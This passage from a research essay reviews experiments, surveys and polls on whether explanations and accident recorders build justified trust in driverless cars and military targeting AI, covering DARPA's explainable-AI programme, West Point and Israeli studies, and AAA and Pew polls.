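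Two recent driving studies have also asked people about trust. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recruited 206 licensed drivers online and gave them a car interface with either a lot of information or a little. The drivers looked at computer-generated images of a journey, chose an action such as taking control, and then rated their confidence, comfort and trust. Choosing an action is closer to relying on the car than giving a rating is, but a bad choice had no consequences because the drivers were only looking at images.

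*When2Talk* (2026) studies when a car should speak or stay silent. Its trust score averages people's ratings of how confident they felt in the car's decisions about communicating and how reliable and trustworthy those decisions were. A passenger who doubts that the car can drive could therefore still give it a high score for interrupting only when necessary.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 to help users rely on AI systems correctly. A presentation by DARPA (2025) describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions and must understand the reasons for them to "appropriately trust" the system. This user should be able to say, among other things, "I know when to trust you".

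The research teams ran user studies with about 12,700 participants. Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, summarized the findings in slides for the US National Academies (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need the help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel out the benefit.

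Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, the opposite of what happened with the beer reviews and the LSAT, but the slides give no figures. DARPA had originally planned to test the teams' methods on common problems but let them use a wide range of tasks instead, so there is no simple way to compare their results. One plausible reason for the difference from the beer and LSAT results is that some explanations expose mistakes. If a heat map for an image labelled "tank" highlights the trees in the background, a user can see that something is wrong. Highlighting the cheerful words in a mixed review makes the whole review look cheerful, which can hide a mistake.

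Another result shows that people can understand a system without being able to tell when it is right. A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built software that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by displaying similar X-rays. After seeing these explanations, radiologists could predict the software's diagnosis more accurately than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. Similarly, a soldier may know what a targeting system will recommend without knowing whether the target is a school.

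### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of its wings and tail. After answering, they received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey that had given the public the same task.

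On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These are percentages of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the team estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

Kahn and colleagues say military education and exposure to AI are a likely reason for the difference between the cadets and the public, but that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task may also contribute. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing. People who can identify an aircraft themselves don't need an explanation to see that the advice is wrong. But the difference remained after the team adjusted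 for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't fully explain it.

The team also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of software. This figure is probably too high, because the total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, there should be about 524 such trials in all, close to the 516 the team counts. The team counted advice as followed only when someone switched answers, so a cadet who was already right and kept that answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that people may keep their answers out of self-confidence.

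Participants in this experiment received no explanation of the advice, but they did learn whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing. Cadets switched almost twice as often for the tested adviser, while the public made almost no distinction. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is reasonable, but it could not make the cadets more accurate in this experiment because both advisers were wrong equally often.

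### Israeli personnel and recommended strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the abstract, quoted by the security writer Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked a lot of collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

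*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. More detailed information eliminated this gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

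Shereshevsky's account compares approvals of strikes by whether officers or software recommended them, but does not compare them by whether the target was right. The gap in approvals therefore shows that people relied on the two sources differently, but not which recommendations they should have approved. Closing the gap with extra detail was an improvement if the software was as good as the officers, but if it was worse, the detail made people too willing to accept its targets.

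The results also differ from the over-reliance that Hawley found among Patriot crews and that Bloomberg's sources described at Central Command. One reason may be that the experiments were short and calm. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli study as an experimental survey, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen a system get things right for months has much more reason to stop checking it than someone answering a survey.

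Simulations can get closer to real conditions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put participants in realistic scenes where they had to decide whether to shoot, and recorded what they did.

### Explanations that people can check cheaply

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that the results conflict because an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the system's answer. The explanation doesn't have to describe the system's reasoning, and a faithful description may be useless to someone who cannot use it to check the answer.

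*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) provides the best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. In five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. How much they over-relied on it depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. Vasconcelos argues that over-reliance is not inevitable, because people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain.

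In an invented example, an AI is wrong one time in ten, a person earns 50 cents for each correct answer, and checking always catches a mistake. Checking therefore earns the person an average of 5 cents per answer. If a check takes a minute, that is $3 an hour, and the person will probably skip it. If the explanation cuts the check to five seconds, the rate rises to $36 an hour.

This theory fits most of the experiments above. A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" can check by looking through the windscreen. The people in Kaufman's study could see that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian, so the wrong explanation made them more suspicious. Solving an LSAT question took people about a minute, and checking a well-written argument for the wrong answer can take just as long. Many readers would find the argument convincing. To test the theory, researchers need to measure how easy each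 explanation is to check before they see whether it helped, because otherwise they can call any explanation that failed "hard to check".

Fok argues that most tasks do not allow easy checking, whatever the explanation. Targeting can be one of these tasks. A reason such as "listed as IRGC facility" gives a reviewer nothing to compare with the outside world, whereas a reviewer could have checked a recent satellite image of the Minab school in seconds.

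Under time pressure, each check takes up more of the time available, but few studies combine a deadline with an explanation. The West Point cadets worked to a deadline without explanations. Drivers in Koo's simulator had both, since each message came only about a second before the car braked. The longest message went with the safest driving but also the most anxiety. A single team checking the first day's targets in Iran would have had 86 seconds for each, enough to use an explanation that takes ten seconds to check but not one that takes five minutes.

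When time is short, people may have to decide in advance which kinds of advice to accept. Fok distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the accepted advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether accepting it was a sensible policy. An operator who accepts warnings from a system that is right 99 times in 100 may be following a good policy even when a warning is wrong. Investigators who know only the outcome could easily blame that operator unfairly. To judge the policy, they would need to know how accurate the system was and what the operator was told about it.

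### Reading the record afterwards

In all these driving and military experiments, people received explanations before or while they made a decision or rated a system. No participants were given the stored record of an accident and asked to work out why the system had acted. Turek lists "after action reviews" among the uses of explainable AI, but none of the user findings in the slides is about them. The closest tests are the three RoboTIPS mock accidents, which had no comparison group.

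Results from live explanations may not apply to investigators, who have weeks instead of seconds and can replay the event, interview witnesses and test a stated reason by changing the input. If Fok is right, explanations should help investigators more than they help operators. A DARPA project gives some support for this. People used an explanation tool to look for hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in image classifiers, and they could test each suspected trigger on the classifier. They did better than the automated detection systems available in September 2020.

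Investigators can also be misled. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Federico Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. The RoboTIPS investigators had a similar worry about incomplete logs. A fluent sentence about why a car braked might be more persuasive than a column of sensor readings.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how recorded reasons affect crash investigations. Researchers would stage crashes in a simulator, so that they knew the true cause of each, and divide investigators into three groups. One group would receive only the sensor log, another the log with a faithful reason, and the third the log with a plausible but false reason. If the third group found the true cause less often than the first, a recorder that stored unfaithful reasons would be worse than one that stored none.

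## Experiments and surveys on public trust

Most people who share the road with driverless cars will never supervise one, and few civilians have any say in how an army picks its targets. The ethical black box was partly meant for these people, since its inventors argued that robots without a recorder were unlikely to win public trust. No published experiment appears to have tested this claim by telling only some participants that a vehicle carries a recorder or by varying who controls its data, and the closest evidence comes from a survey.

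### What people say about recorders

Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues questioned 317 people in the UK for *I can do anything with my AV data* (2024). One of the researchers, Marina Jirotka, had helped propose the ethical black box. Half of the respondents agreed that recording devices would increase trust in autonomous vehicles, while 84 percent thought the devices would help verify liability after an accident and 75 percent thought they would make vehicles safer.

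The survey also asked what trust in these vehicles depends on. Respondents most often agreed that it depends on being able to determine the cause of an incident (86 percent), making sure mistakes did not happen again (85 percent) and finding a responsible party (81 percent). A recorder can help with all three but isn't enough for any of them. Eighty percent wanted an independent body to investigate accidents.

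Support for access to all of a vehicle's data depended on who would get it:

| Who should have access | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Police | 87 percent |
| Lawyers for people in the accident | 82 percent |
| Insurers | 73 percent |
| Independent accident investigators | 71 percent |
| Anyone involved in the accident | 63 percent |
| Manufacturer | 58 percent |
| Department for Transport | 40 percent |

In practice the manufacturer often has the data first, and in the Key Largo case the victims' lawyers struggled to get it. Recorders could also somewhat reduce trust in a company, because 70 percent of respondents saw them as a potential threat to privacy and 79 percent opposed recording conversations in the car. Respondents were much more comfortable with video of the road. Pattinson and colleagues pointed out that international rules did not then require any video. The camera images in the 2026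 UN rules partly close that gap.

The sample was small, and the respondents were predicting their own reactions. Someone who agrees that a recorder would increase trust may not think about recorders when a robotaxi pulls up.

### Explainability and trust across 90 studies

Researchers have tested explanations far more often than recorders. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

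Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate, but its square is 0.04, so explainability accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people using the more explainable half of systems would have above-average trust, compared with 44 for the less explainable half.

The results also varied widely between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 percent of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular explanation will affect trust in a driverless car.

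Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves to be trusted. Suppose two cars give equally clear explanations, but one crashes ten times as often. If the explanations raise passengers' trust by the same amount in both, a study of either car would find the same correlation between explanations and trust. A study would also have to measure the cars' reliability to show that the trust was justified in one and dangerous in the other.

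### Trust after something goes wrong

A recorder matters most after a failure, when people have a reason to distrust the machine. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) examined the questions people would ask a driverless car in scenarios that included crashes. About 24 percent of the questions concerned repairing trust. One participant asked whether the car could have done anything to avoid the crash, which investigators could answer with a counterfactual test. Another asked, "Is this sort of near-crash a common occurrence with these vehicles?" To answer that, the company would have to search the logs of its whole fleet and publish the number of near-crashes, since one car's log covers only that car.

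Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (2026), tested how a company's response affects trust, though after a cyber attack rather than a crash. In their first experiment, 163 people in the UK read a star-rated review of a driverless car and watched an animated journey. The car dealt with a bus four times without trouble, and then its dashboard malfunctioned. The researchers told all the participants that this was a cyber attack. Half then read four positive statements about the company's response, and the others read four negative ones.

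Average trust in the car fell from 80 out of 100 after the review to 34 at the end, and trust in the company fell from 70 to 33. The response made a large difference to the final ratings:

| Final trust (0 to 100) | Positive response | Negative response | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| In this car | 44 | 25 | 0.12 |
| In the company | 48 | 18 | 0.29 |
| In driverless cars generally | 47 | 35 | 0.05 |

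The effect size is partial eta squared, so a value of 0.29 means that the response accounts for 29 percent of the variation in trust that the experiment's other factors leave unexplained. The effect was largest for trust in the company that responded, but a bad response also reduced trust in other companies' cars.

Every group heard about a response before rating its final trust, so these figures do not show how much a good response repaired trust and how much a bad one damaged it further. Each response combined four statements, so the results also do not show which statement mattered. Participants had no reason to doubt the statements, whereas the public usually hears about a company's response from the company itself.

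The star ratings may be a better guide to how people would react to a recorder, because they described a precaution taken in advance. Participants saw that the car scored 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 out of 5 for cyber security, alongside nine other ratings that stayed the same. Before the journey, a medium or high score raised trust in the company but made no significant difference to trust in the car. After the attack, the score had no significant effect on trust in the company or the car. From their three experiments in the UK and Japan, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues conclude that better preparation can raise trust before an attack. A recorder might likewise raise trust in the company before a failure but not after one. Researchers could test this by replacing the security score with a statement that the company, an independent body or nobody held a recording of the failure.

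A car's conversational style may affect trust less than its maker's behavior does. In *Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues showed 147 people an animated crash, varying the car's conversational style and whether a humanoid robot was present. They found no direct effect on trust, but they had planned for 300 participants and could easily have missed a small effect. A stored record can explain an action only afterwards. In Pradhan, Yang and Robert's simulator study of 32 participants, explanations given after the action did little to increase trust.

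Apologies have not worked consistently either. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) reviews experiments on autonomous systems and finds no clear pattern in the results. It suggests that differences between people, such as their motivation, may partly explain the inconsistency. No experiment appears to have compared the same crash with and without an independent investigation, which most of Pattinson's respondents wanted.

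Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, in *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (2026), analysed Cruise's posts on X after the San Francisco crash and the public's replies. Replies were more favourable when Cruise's message suited the stage of the crisis and how much people blamed the company. This is a correlation, and news coverage or regulators' decisions could have changed the public mood at the same time. Favourable replies also don't show that Cruise was honest. Cruise had told journalists that the car stopped immediately, and anyone who believed that would naturally have thought better of the company.

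### Polls on driverless cars

American polls from 2025 and 2026 give very different figures for support, largely because they ask different questions.

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. It found that 7 percent would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16 percent somewhat comfortable, and 71 percent uncomfortable. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found in May that 32 percent were enthusiastic about the technology's development and 61 percent were not, which suggests that some people like the idea of driverless cars more than the prospect of riding in one.

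Forty percent of people who had already ridden in a driverless car told Pew they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Riding may have reassured them, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to try it. Nearly 7 percent of all adults are comfortable, and about 2 percent are comfortable and have ridden, so 30 percent of comfortable people have ridden, compared with about 3 percent of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people must have been about nine times as likely to ride. That is possible, but riding probably changed some minds too. Surveying the same people before and after their first ride could separate the two effects.

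### Before and after the crashes

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked about trust and fear for long enough to compare its results with the dates of well-known crashes.

| AAA survey | Afraid of riding | Would trust the car | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two surveys before April 2018 | 78 percent, then 63 percent | – | Before the Tempe death |
| April 2018 | 73 percent | – | One month after the Tempe death |
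| 2020 | – | 12 percent | After the NTSB's report on Tempe |
| 2022 | – | 15 percent | |
| Early 2023 | – | 9 percent | Before the Cruise crash |
| Early 2024 | 66 percent | 9 percent | A few months after the Cruise crash |
| January 2025 | 61 percent | 13 percent | |

The 2018 figures come from the Belfer Center's *When will we trust self-driving cars?*, and the 2020 figure comes from Automotive Fleet's *Americans Still Skeptical of Self-Driving Cars* (2020). F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) gives the two latest figures for fear, and Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the share of people who would trust the car in 2022, 2024 and 2025.

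Fear of self-driving vehicles rose by 10 percentage points soon after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, but there was no similar rise after the Cruise crash. Quartz reported in 2024 that 91 percent of drivers did not trust self-driving vehicles, the same share as a year earlier, before the Cruise crash. Quartz nevertheless wrote that crashes like Cruise's had "no doubt" shaped this view. The 91 percent also includes the roughly one quarter of drivers who were neither afraid nor trusting.

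The crash may still have had an effect that these surveys missed. Trust could have dipped and recovered within a few months, or fallen only in San Francisco. Only 9 percent of drivers trusted the cars beforehand, so trust also had little room to fall. The later rise to 13 percent is only slightly more than chance could produce, because Kelley Blue Book reports a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points for its 2025 survey of 888 people.

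The research firm J.D. Power's index of public confidence in automated vehicles also changed little. It stood at 39 out of 100 in 2026, the same as in 2024 and two points above 2023, according to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026). Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent. This is a reason not to expect information alone to produce trust, although knowing a definition is very different from understanding why a particular car braked.

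### Public attitudes to autonomous weapons

Researchers have also studied how firmly the public opposes autonomous weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) credits a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter as the starting point for his experiments. Americans in those experiments became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect US troops.

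A later US experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested three concerns about autonomous weapons: that they would make mistakes, that nobody would clearly be responsible, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Support depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than systems operated by humans. The evidence that dignity mattered was limited. An audit trail mainly addresses responsibility, for which the abstract reports no effect. If accuracy matters most to the public, a log would improve support mainly by helping engineers reduce errors or by proving that errors were rare.

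Most such experiments have used American participants and often made the enemy a terrorist group, which might have raised support for autonomous weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a 2026 experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied both the enemy and what people were told about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Information about the risk affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

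Explanation itself has received less attention. *The Citizen's View of "Meaningful Human Control"*, a poll in several Western democracies by the analytics company Lone Star Analysis, concludes that the public deeply mistrusts AI it cannot explain. In the least popular option, a computer made all the decisions using AI that "humans may not be able to understand". People could have rejected that option for its lack of human control or for its lack of explanation. A fairer test would keep the weapon, error rate and human supervisor the same and vary only whether investigators could later find out why the weapon fired.

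### The comparison with aviation

Winfield and Jirotka based their claim about trust mainly on a comparison with airliners, but the recorder's effect is hard to isolate because other changes in the same period could also have reassured passengers. US regulators began requiring flight data recorders on high-flying airliners in 1958 and cockpit voice recorders in the 1960s. Congress created the NTSB in 1967, and in the 1970s regulators required equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Jets replaced piston-engined airliners over roughly the same period, and flying became much safer.

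The recorder's benefit also depends on the rest of the system. The recorder gives investigators evidence, they publish a cause, manufacturers and airlines fix the fault, and fewer aircraft crash. If every step is necessary, removing any one would remove the whole benefit, so it makes little sense to credit each step with a percentage of the trust. It is more useful to ask which steps are missing for driverless cars.

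Investigators had a detailed log of the Tempe crash, and the NTSB, an independent agency, published a thorough account. Yet only 12 percent of Americans told AAA in 2020 that they would trust a self-driving car. Few people read NTSB reports, and one investigation could not give the public a record like aviation's, in which crashes became rarer over decades. In the same AAA survey, 47 percent said they would feel safer knowing the car had passed rigorous testing and inspections.

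The UN recording rules could allow a better test, because countries will probably adopt them at different times. Researchers could survey the public in each country before and after the recorders are introduced, and again after investigators publish their first findings from the data. If trust rose only after the findings were published, the recorder would have mattered mainly as a source of evidence. The trust would be justified only if it also fell when the findings were bad.
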